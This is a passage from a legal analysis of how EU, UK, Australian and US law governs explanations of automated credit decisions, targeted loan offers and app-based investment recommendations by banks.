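The entry about scores follows from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the CJEU treated the credit profile the bureau had created as part of CK's personal data. The same should hold for a propensity score. The customer in the earlier example could therefore ask for her data and learn that the bank put her chance of taking the loan at 8%, but not why it chose to offer her that loan.

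A bank can adequately explain a decision above the threshold in a few sentences. If it has refused a credit card, it might write: "Our system refused your application because your score was below the minimum for this card. You went over your overdraft limit three times this year, and this lowered your score the most. If you had stayed within the limit, we would have approved the card. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision." This tells the customer which data mattered most and how it affected the decision, so she has something to dispute. She might reply, for example, that the bank caused one of the three breaches by booking a payment twice.

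The rulings are harder to apply to a choice between products. Suppose a system used uplift and margin to choose which customers to offer a cheap loan, and a court considered this a significant decision. The margin is not personal data, but it is one of the principles behind the result, so the explanation should include it. The bank could probably keep the figure of 400 euros secret and state that it also considers what it earns on each product. Most banks would rather not disclose this, which gives them a reason to keep such offers below the threshold for a significant decision.

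### Credit cards in Hamburg

Data protection authorities had begun to fine financial companies for poor explanations before the second ruling. Berlin's authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for not properly explaining why an automated system refused a credit card application, according to *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Hamburg's data protection authority followed with a larger fine of 492,000 euros against an unnamed financial company, announced in its press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company's system had refused credit cards to several people who had good credit. When they asked why, the company's answers were too general for them to understand the decision.

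People with bad credit can usually guess why a lender refused them, but these applicants could not, which made the vague answers worse. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), the authority's activity report, says the company was required to explain in understandable terms, when it collected the data, which criteria its system applies. If an applicant asks later, the company must also tell her which factors were decisive in her own case. The authority considered the refusals significant because people without a credit card often cannot book a hotel or rent a car.

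During the proceedings, the company and the authority worked out wording for refusal letters that customers could understand and that protected the company's legitimate secrets. This suggests that a lender can do both. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated, and the company accepted the fine.

The Hamburg applicants at least received a refusal. If a preliminary check removes a customer from a card campaign, she gets no letter, so she is unlikely to ask for an explanation or complain to the authority.

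### Credit assessments under the Consumer Credit Directive

For loans, a newer rule avoids much of the argument about the threshold. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive lets the consumer ask for human intervention. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and, where relevant, say that it used automated processing and that she has a right to a human assessment.

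Article 18 applies if the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Under Article 22, the parties could argue at length about how much the officer contributed. Article 18 also does not require the consumer to show that the decision affected her significantly.

The article still gives the customer with the loan banner no right to know why the system preferred the loan to the savings account. A customer who accepts a pre-approved loan should be able to get an explanation of the assessment behind it. But it is less certain that a customer excluded by the same check can get one, because she never applied. A cautious lender would answer her anyway, since it must already be able to explain the check to the people who passed it.

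### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and places its heaviest duties for permitted uses on high-risk systems. Point 5(b) of its Annex III classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets this point. They are a consultation draft, so their examples could change in the final version.

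Under the draft, a system that classifies customers to make them personalised marketing offers is not high-risk, as long as the classification plays no part in assessing their creditworthiness. Profiling affects this only if the system already has a purpose listed in Annex III. The provider of such a system can normally avoid the high-risk category by showing that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as a credit-scoring model does almost by definition.

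A system intended to assess creditworthiness is high-risk under the AI Act even if a loan officer reviews every case, because the classification depends only on the system's purpose. The Act covers only AI, so an eligibility check based on a few hand-written rules, such as a minimum salary, probably falls outside it, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply.

The European Commission gives no example of a pre-approved loan, but two of its public health examples are similar. A system that checks people's eligibility for preventive screening when inviting them is high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided that nobody uses its results to decide who gets it. By the same reasoning, an AI system that checks whether customers could repay before inviting them to borrow would be high-risk, but one that only predicts their interest in a loan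 would not.

The draft also lists offers of loans and higher credit card limits among the essential services that bring a credit assessment under point 5(b), but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure or travel. This distinction is hard to apply because people also spend ordinary personal loans on holidays. It may matter little in practice, since a system used for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk, and many banks would not want to build a separate credit model just for travel loans.

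The treatment of interest rates seems more doubtful. A pricing system is outside point 5(b) even if it uses a credit score from another system, but a single system that both scores the customer and sets her rate is inside. Two banks could therefore quote the same rates from the same data and have different duties for their pricing. Another passage of the draft guards against splitting systems in this way by treating connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The final version ought to settle how the two passages fit together.

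Emotion detection has its own entry in the Act. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if it infers callers' emotions in a call centre from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices, even if the company only wants to measure satisfaction or pass angry callers to a human. The same would apply to a bank that used such a system to time a loan offer. The definition requires biometric data such as a voice or a face, so software that looks for anger in the wording of a typed chat appears to fall outside it. The Commission's draft also excludes a system that personalises advertising by guessing customers' gender from the way they type, because gender is not one of the sensitive characteristics covered.

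Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company takes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a human takes with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so a borrower would often use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive first. Ordinary marketing is not high-risk, so the right does not cover most offers.

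The Act's rules for the systems in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026. A law that postpones them to 2 December 2027 came into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so it can have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Plans to change Article 22

A bill in the Digital Omnibus package, which also includes the law that delayed the AI Act, would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed the bill on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to automate its refusals. The bill would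 remove that argument but keep the customer's right to contest the decision.

The member states seem to have been unconvinced. The digital rights network EDRi reported that their first compromise text had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council, Parliament and Commission will negotiate next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those talks produce a law, the existing Article 22 and both rulings apply.

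### Britain and Australia

Britain loosened its rule on automated decisions in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Companies may now rely on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including legitimate interest, to make solely automated decisions with significant effects. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Banks probably gain most in pre-approved credit, where they no longer need the customer's explicit consent or a contract that makes the check necessary.

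Customers keep most of their protections after the decision. The company has to give them information about it and let them comment, contest it and have a human intervene. The threshold is still a legal or similarly significant effect, so the four offers would probably be classified much as they are in the EU. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a company judging whether there was such involvement has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but need not follow it, because the Court gave it after Britain had left the EU.

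From 10 December 2026, companies covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, and which kinds of decisions these are. This includes decisions that a human makes, if a program does something substantially and directly related to them. A bank therefore has to mention its credit models even if loan officers make the final decision.

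Australian customers do not gain a right to have their own cases explained or to contest them. For offers, however, the Australian duty is wider than the European rules, because it also covers refusing or failing to make a decision, whether the effect on the person is good or bad. A bank that uses a program to choose whom to invite to a cheaper loan should therefore consider whether its policy has to mention the people it leaves out.

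## What must a United States bank explain when it targets or withholds credit offers?

In the United States, a customer's right to an explanation depends on whether she asked for credit, whereas in Europe it depends mainly on how much the decision affects her. A United States bank that turns down her application for a $500 credit card must give her its reasons, but it doesn't have to explain why it left her out of a campaign for a cheap loan, even if the loan would have saved her thousands of dollars.

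The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which is written by a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB rewrote parts of the regulation in April 2026 but did not change the duty to give reasons.

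### What triggers a notice

An adverse action notice is the statement a lender must send when it refuses credit or makes its terms worse. Most of the definition appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2014), the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets the deadlines. For one customer, the rules work out roughly like this:

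| What happens | Is a notice due? |
|---|---|
| She applies for a loan and the bank refuses | Yes, within 30 days |
| She asks for $10,000, the bank offers $5,000 and she takes it | No |
| She asks for $10,000, the bank offers $5,000 and she does not take it | Yes, within 90 days of the counteroffer |
| The bank cuts her card limit but not most other customers' | Yes, unless she is behind on that account |
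| The bank cuts the limit on nearly all cards of that type | No |
| She asks for a higher card limit and the bank refuses | Yes |
| The bank shows her a loan offer and she ignores it | No |
| The bank's system never shows her the loan | No |

The last two rows follow from the word "application". People who have not applied for credit have not suffered adverse action, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *What Every Financial Institution Should Know Before Making Firm Offers of Credit* (2017). A bank can therefore use an offer-selection system to check a million customers against its lending criteria and rule out half of them without sending any notices.

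A customer can sometimes get a notice by asking whether she would qualify. If the bank says it would not approve her because of a past bankruptcy, it has denied an application, and the notice rules apply. If it tells her which amounts and rates she could get and how to apply, it may treat her question as only an inquiry. A bank that responds to a question about its cheapest loan by describing a more expensive one may therefore have steered her toward that loan without denying an application.

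### What counts as a specific reason

The notice must either contain the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. A lender cannot just write that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, the CFPB says a lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

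A lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she moved too recently. European law requires more, since the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person must be able to understand how a company used her data.

When a lender refuses someone because of a credit score, it has to work out which factors mattered most. The CFPB's commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she fell furthest short. One method uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender has a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 108:

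| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Overdraft use | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 110 | 130 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 15 on overdraft use, so income ranks first. Compared with all applicants, she is 22 points short on income and 30 on overdraft use, so overdraft use ranks first. Regulation B allows either ranking, so two lenders with the same scorecard could give her different ideas of what to fix before she applies again.

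Both methods assume that each factor earns its own points. In a neural network the factors interact, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed, usually by feature attribution. The regulation allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but similarity is hard to check when the model has no points to compare.

Lenders often combine scores with fixed rules, as offer-selection systems do. The reasons they give for refusing an applicant must then come from the part of the process that she failed. If an automatic rule against recent bankruptcies stopped her, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If she passed the score and a loan officer refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The lender also cannot simply copy the factors that lowered her credit bureau score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit bureaus and the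 use of their reports, requires it to disclose those factors separately.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complicated to explain. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason was something else. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably need to write more than "purchasing history".

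The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) revoked both circulars in May 2025, along with a circular on steering by digital intermediaries such as comparison sites and an interpretive rule on digital marketers. The agency withdrew 67 documents in all, though the withdrawals may not be permanent, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

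The notice contains no objection to either circular on algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB does not question the content of any of the documents. This is correct except for a footnote criticising an opinion about fees for account information. The CFPB gave general reasons, mainly that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies.

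The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted a regulation that is still in force. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal and makes no exception for complex models. Lenders lost a set of worked examples, and they probably also face less pressure from the CFPB, which announced in the withdrawal notice that it would limit its enforcement to what the law requires of it. Other federal regulators and the states can still act, and applicants can sue for their actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

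### Prescreened offers

American law closely regulates one kind of unsolicited offer, the prescreened credit offer. A lender gives a credit bureau a list of criteria, such as a score above 700 and no missed payments in two years, and the bureau returns the names of people who meet them. These people have not applied for anything or agreed to let the lender see their data. The FCRA allows prescreening only if the lender makes everyone on the list a firm offer of credit.

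When a consumer responds to an offer, the lender must apply the same criteria that it set before it obtained the list, according to the law firm McGlinchey's *Deep Dive into Consumer Finance*. It may check that she still meets them, and may apply further criteria only if it set those in advance too. If it turns her down, it owes her an adverse action notice because she has now applied.

Each written offer must also carry an opt-out notice with a short part and a long part. Under the CFPB's rule, the short part tells the consumer in simple words that she can stop prescreened offers, and gives a toll-free number. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Tired of Receiving Unwanted Credit Card Offers?*, she must also be told that the lender used her credit report and that she received the offer because she met its criteria. This is about as close as American law comes to explaining an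 offer to its recipient, though she still does not find out what the criteria were.

The lender has to keep them on file, though. The FCRA requires it to store the criteria for at least three years after the offer, including those on creditworthiness and any collateral, as the article *Prescreened Solicitations* sets out. Regulation B has its own rule in the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, under which the lender must keep three things for 25 months:

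- the text of the solicitation
- the list of criteria it used to select recipients
- any complaints about the solicitation

If a campaign offers different amounts, rates or fees, the lender must keep a copy of each version. It must also keep the criteria that decide who gets the letter and who gets credit, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*.

The 25-month rule arose from a concern about discrimination. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2003), which wrote Regulation B at the time, described in a memo the concern that a lender could use race or sex to exclude people from a mailing without necessarily breaking the regulation, because those people had never applied. With the criteria on file, an examiner can at least see how the lender chose recipients.

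These rules fit modern offer selection badly. A list of criteria such as "score above 700" is easy to store, but a system that ranks products by uplift and margin has no such list. The closest equivalent would be a record of the model versions, margins and hand-written rules in use on the day of the offer. The commentary does not address this case.

The bigger gap arises because the regulation uses the FCRA's definition of a prescreened solicitation, under which a firm offer is based on a credit report. A bank that picks loan banners using only its own account data is not prescreening, so neither record rule clearly applies. An examiner can therefore audit a mailing based on two or three credit bureau criteria more easily than a banner based on every payment the customer has made. For the banner, the examiner has to rely on the bank's own policies and supervisors' general guidance on models.

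### The April 2026 rewrite

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal for *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) and adopted the rule unchanged. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

The first change is that Regulation B now rejects disparate impact, which it used to recognise as an "effects test". Under this doctrine, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that ground.

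This matters for offer selection because a model that never uses race may still use neighbourhood or shopping data that correlate with it. Under the old test, an examiner could ask whether a less unequal model would have served the bank as well. The test now depends on what the bank intended, and commenters told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the choice. The agency replied that liability under the old test could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit, and that the wording of the statute decides the matter in any case.

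The second change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The Federal Reserve introduced that ban in 1975 because the ECOA protects only applicants, so a lender could evade it by putting people off before they applied. The ban used to cover acts and practices as well as words, but it now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. It applies only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that the words or images would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

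Under the new text, a decision about where to advertise no longer counts as a statement, and encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. A personalised loan banner is this kind of encouragement, so if a system shows it mostly to men, the women who never see it have no claim for discouragement. The CFPB acknowledged that lenders may leave some groups out of advertising campaigns, and that some people may not learn about credit products as a result.

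The third change bars companies from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join a special purpose credit program, a lending scheme for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders.

Regulation B keeps the results of some voluntary self-tests by banks out of lawsuits. The CFPB removed prospective applicants from the list of people who may not obtain those results, and described the change as a technical correction. State attorneys general warned that banks would test themselves less if people who never applied could use the results against them.

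Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and the rules on notices and records have not changed. In its July examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the CFPB still instructs examiners to collect prescreened solicitations and their selection criteria, and to check that the criteria do not discriminate. The CFPB also treats marketing that emphasises different credit products to different people on the basis of age as a warning sign. An offer-selection system that takes age as an input may well do this, so a bank should be able to tell an examiner whether its system does.

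Dropping its older checks altogether would be risky for a bank. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some state laws allow them too. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that it is also unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the ECOA. A federal appeals court upheld the ban on discouragement in its older, wider form in 2024, but the CFPB cites the same ruling as proof that it has broad discretion over the ban, including to narrow it.

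### California and Colorado

California seems at first the state most likely to fill the gap. Its privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, defined as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including whether to provide a loan or a bank account, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the technology before using it, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it worked in their case.

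Two exceptions remove most of this for a bank's offers. Under the rules, advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision. An earlier draft would have covered profiling for behavioural advertising, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected. California's privacy act also exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, which covers most of what a bank knows about its retail customers. This exemption applies to the data, not the bank, so the rules could still cover a bank's decisions about non-customers, such as job applicants.

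Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires something like a more detailed adverse action notice. When an AI system plays a substantial part in refusing someone a loan, the company must give the principal reasons, how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person can correct wrong data and appeal to a human. The act treats a bank as compliant if regulators already examine it under standards that are at least equivalent. Like the ECOA, the act mainly covers the provision, denial and terms of a service, so it would be hard to apply to an offer the customer never sees.

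In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for negotiating changes. A bank should check the current statute before building a process around the 2024 version.

### Liability for what the bank promised

A bank that chooses to describe its system is liable if the description is false. In August 2022 the CFPB took action against Hello Digit, a company whose app analysed customers' current accounts and automatically moved money into savings. The company had guaranteed that the transfers would not cause overdrafts and promised to refund the fees if they did. The transfers did cause overdrafts, and the company often refused refunds. The CFPB ordered it to compensate customers and fined it $2.7 million.

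The case was about deception, so the agency only had to show that customers had been promised something they did not get. It did not have to show how the algorithm worked or that the company should have explained it. The same reasoning could apply to a banner headed "chosen to save you money" if the system behind it ranks loans by margin. "Recommended for you" is vaguer, and a bank could argue that it promises nothing in particular. Bank lawyers may conclude that giving no explanation is safest, even though the rule is meant to protect customers from being misled.

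### Should steering carry a duty to explain?

The argument over the 2026 rule was mostly about discrimination, but much of it also applies to explanations. Consumer groups told the CFPB that targeted marketing tools exclude people as well as reach them, and that people who never hear of a loan cannot apply for it. They also get no refusal letter in which they might spot a mistake, such as a wrong income estimate.

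One commenter added that mortgage lenders must report the applications they deny but not the people who never applied. A lender that wants to discriminate therefore has an incentive to do so before people apply. This is a good reason for some kind of accountability at the marketing stage.

Lenders replied that they target advertisements to find borrowers and that this does not stop anyone else from applying. The CFPB agreed, reasoning that people are unlikely to feel discouraged by an advertisement they have never seen. Explaining every withheld offer would also be impractical, since a large bank withholds millions each time its system runs. The reasons would often be mundane, such as another product ranking slightly higher.

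The lenders' reply is less convincing for offers by invitation only, and for a customer who takes the loan she sees because she assumes it is the best she can get. Even then, extending the 25-month rule to credit offers that a bank selects from its own data seems a better remedy than a letter for every unshown offer. For more than twenty years, lenders have kept the criteria for their mailings, so the principle is not new. An examiner could then find out why a group of customers never saw the cheaper loan, and the bank would have records to consult if one of those customers asked.

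## When does a recommendation in an app become regulated advice?

A bank rarely has to tell a customer why its app showed her a particular loan banner. If the same app recommends an investment fund, the bank may have to check that the fund suits her knowledge, finances and aims, and explain why in writing, even if she never asked for a recommendation. These duties depend partly on how the message is worded, so two banks that run the same model can have different obligations.

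### The European test

MiFID II, the directive that has governed investment services in the EU since 2018, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments, such as shares, bonds and funds. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national supervisors of investment firms, and ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) breaks the definition into five conditions. A message is advice only if it meets all of them:

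- It recommends something and does not merely inform.
- It concerns buying, selling or holding a particular financial instrument.
- It presents the instrument as suitable for the person, or rests on a consideration of her circumstances.
- It does not address the public alone.
- The person receives it as an investor or potential investor, or as an agent for one.

Whether a recommendation counts as regulated advice does not depend on whether the customer acts on it or pays for it, or on whether it comes from an adviser or from software. The briefing does not bind national supervisors, but it shows banks what to expect from them.

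A loan or an ordinary savings account is not a financial instrument, so neither offer in the earlier example can be investment advice. Suppose the bank adds investment funds to its offer-selection system, and a customer with 15,000 euros in her current account sees one of three messages.

A general article on the difference between shares and bonds normally counts as generic advice, which falls outside the definition of regulated advice, because it names no particular fund. Even a list of "funds of the month" is normally not advice if the bank publishes it for everyone, but that can change once the bank sends the list to individual clients. A system that selects which article each customer reads comes close to sending content to individual clients.

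"Customers like you bought this fund" is very probably advice. ESMA gives almost the same sentence, "people like you tend to buy this product", as an example of presenting a product as suitable without using the word "suitable". The message names a fund, appears in the customer's own app and compares her with other investors. Adding "this is not investment advice" would not help, because a disclaimer does not change the meaning of the rest of the message.

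The hardest case is a banner that names a fund without giving a reason, such as "Discover our Global Equity Fund", when a model chose the fund based on the customer's balances, age and salary. Read literally, the definition covers this banner because the bank considered her circumstances. ESMA is more lenient. It says that selecting recipients by age, or because they hold no similar products, does not automatically make a message advice, but that highlighting the personal circumstances that led the bank to contact someone very probably does. The client's reasonable expectations also matter. Someone who gave the bank information for a mortgage cannot assume that the bank is using it when she later buys funds online without advice.

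"We chose this fund because you have 15,000 euros in your current account and no investments" is a better explanation than a bare banner, but it is also more likely to be advice. A bank that wants to avoid an adviser's duties therefore has a reason to explain less. Saying nothing is not a reliable defence, though, because a bank cannot escape the definition by ignoring information that the client could reasonably expect it to consider. Customers may well expect the bank to consider their payments if it tells them in its privacy notice that it analyses those payments to select offers.

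The layout of a page can matter too. In one of ESMA's worked cases, a firm is not giving advice when it shows five funds with equal prominence and leaves the choice to the client. In another, the firm is giving advice because a button labelled "Find out which fund is suitable for you" leads to a questionnaire, after which one or more funds are highlighted. ESMA also does not count a search tool as advice when it filters hundreds of funds by criteria the client selects. A list that puts the fund with the highest expected profit at the top lies between these cases, since the bank set the criterion and the client cannot see it.

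### The suitability report

Once a message counts as advice, the bank must assess suitability before making the recommendation. It needs to know the client's investment experience, her finances, including how much she could afford to lose, and her aims, including her risk tolerance and any preference for sustainable products. Without this information it may not recommend anything. The bank can learn part of her finances from payment data, but very little about how she would feel if a fund lost a third of its value. A bank that sends "customers like you bought this fund" to 100,000 people based on their propensity scores has therefore probably broken the rule for each of them.

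A retail client must also receive a suitability report, normally before the transaction. The report outlines the advice and explains how it fits the client's objectives and circumstances. It might read: "You want to invest 10,000 euros for at least ten years, you have owned funds before, and you told us you could bear a loss of a third. This fund holds shares worldwide and can fall sharply in a single year, but you do not expect to need the money soon." The bank must also keep a record of its assessment, usually for at least five years.

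Few other financial rules require an explanation of an individual recommendation as readable as the suitability report. The report explains why the fund is right for the client, whereas *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned how a company had used a person's data to reach a result. The report does not have to explain why the system ranked that fund above twenty others that would also have been right for her, so it can be accurate without mentioning the bank's margin. The bank separately discloses the costs and any payments it receives from the fund's provider.

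The same duties apply to automated advice. Under ESMA's suitability guidelines, firms should tell clients how far humans are involved, whether they can reach one, and how their answers affect the recommendation. Firms should also document the design of their algorithms, test them, control changes, and be able to stop the service if they find an error. *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), ESMA's statement on retail investment services, lists biased algorithms, poor data and a lack of transparency among the risks. It keeps management responsible for decisions made with AI and sets neither a lighter nor a heavier standard for it.

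The EU is changing some of these rules through its Retail Investment Strategy. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 18 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on the Retail investment Strategy* (2025). The Council endorsed the final text in June 2026, and the law firm Matheson, in *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), expected Parliament to vote on it in September. *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists the main changes, which include revised suitability assessments, new tests for payments from product providers to firms, and a duty on distributors to compare a product's value for money with that of its peers. Linklaters did not expect publication before the last quarter of 2026. Most of the changes apply 30 months after publication, so banks have to work with the present suitability rules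 until around the second quarter of 2029.

### A call to action in the United States

In the United States, the main rule is Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied since June 2020 to brokers who make recommendations to retail customers. Banks commonly sell funds through an affiliated broker, which the rule then covers. Like MiFID II, the rule does not cover ordinary loans or savings accounts.

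The SEC chose not to define "recommendation". It looks at whether a message could reasonably be seen as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely the sender tailors the message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. An app that shows the message "customers like you bought this fund" is therefore probably making a recommendation, while one that publishes a general article normally isn't.

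American guidance from 2001 is clearer than ESMA's about a banner that gives no reason. The brokers' self-regulatory body, then called NASD and now FINRA, gave the example of a firm that analyses a customer's financial or online activity, with or without her knowledge, and then sends her specific investment suggestions, which it treated as a recommendation. Because this depended on how the firm picked the investment, a broker gains little by hiding the reason.

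An American broker that makes a recommendation must have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the customer's best interest, considering the risks, rewards and costs. The broker may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's, and it must disclose the material facts about its conflicts of interest. But the customer does not get a European-style report on why the recommendation suits her. The SEC did not require brokers to document the basis of every recommendation, although it encouraged this in some cases. So an American broker may owe duties on more messages than a European bank and still explain less to the customer.

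### The withdrawn proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a broader rule. According to *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), by the law firm Vedder Price, the aim was to prevent firms from using predictive analytics and similar technologies to influence investors in ways that harmed them and benefited the firm. The proposal covered investment advisers as well as brokers, and it applied to interactions with investors in general, so it could cover a notification or design feature that fell short of a recommendation.

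Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that one of the withdrawn proposals would have required firms to evaluate their technology for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. The proposal treated a technology as conflicted if it took the firm's own interest into account at all, as a formula that multiplies uplift by margin explicitly does.

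Opponents objected mainly to the proposal's scope. The definition, quoted in *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix" or similar method that, among other things, predicts or guides investment behaviour, so a spreadsheet could meet it. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, complained of broad and prescriptive compliance burdens, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Opponents also argued that existing rules required brokers and advisers to deal with their conflicts of interest.

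The scope looks too wide, and a narrower rule for systems that choose what each investor sees would have answered much of the criticism. The refusal to rely on disclosure is easier to defend. An investor who taps a notification is unlikely to have read the broker's list of conflicts first, and the system can learn which wording makes her tap.

The SEC (2025) withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. To return to the subject, it must publish a new proposal and invite comments again. Regulation Best Interest still covers recommendations, which leaves a gap for prompts that influence a customer without recommending a particular investment or strategy.

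### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain kept the personal recommendation test when it left the EU, but also has two other relevant regimes. The broader one is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA has applied since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Their products must offer fair value, and their communications must equip customers to make informed decisions.

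The Duty covers loans and savings accounts as well as funds, so it is the only regime in this section that applies to both offers in the earlier example. It also works differently from the others, because it requires the bank to monitor what happens to its customers, act when the results are poor, and report to its board at least once a year. It gives a customer no right to hear why she saw the loan. A bank could explain every offer perfectly and still fail to meet the Duty if the people who accept its offers tend to end up in difficulty.

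### Suggestions for groups of customers

The other regime, targeted support, covers investments and pensions. Only 9% of British adults received regulated advice about them in the year to May 2024, and firms hesitate to give the rest specific help in case it counts as advice. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) therefore sets out rules under which an authorised firm may give a personal recommendation without assessing the individual in full. The FCA confirmed the rules in February 2026, to start in April. Firms need a separate permission to use them.

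The firm first defines a segment, a group of customers who share a need and, where relevant, some characteristics. It then prepares a suggestion suitable for the whole segment before matching individual customers to that segment. A bank might define a segment of people who have more than £10,000 in cash and no investments, and who do not expect to need the money for five years. It would exclude those with expensive debts and suggest a diversified fund to the rest.

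When the customer receives the suggestion, the bank must call the service "Targeted Support" and tell her which characteristics put her in the segment. It must also tell her that it designed the suggestion for the group, not for her individually, and whether it considered only its own products. Under ESMA's briefing, by contrast, giving her the reason could turn the message into advice. The British approach seems better on this point, because it does not put a bank at a disadvantage for explaining its suggestion.

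Telling a customer that "customers like you bought this fund" would still not be enough, because a fund can be popular with a group without being suitable for it, and the customer would not learn what "like you" means.

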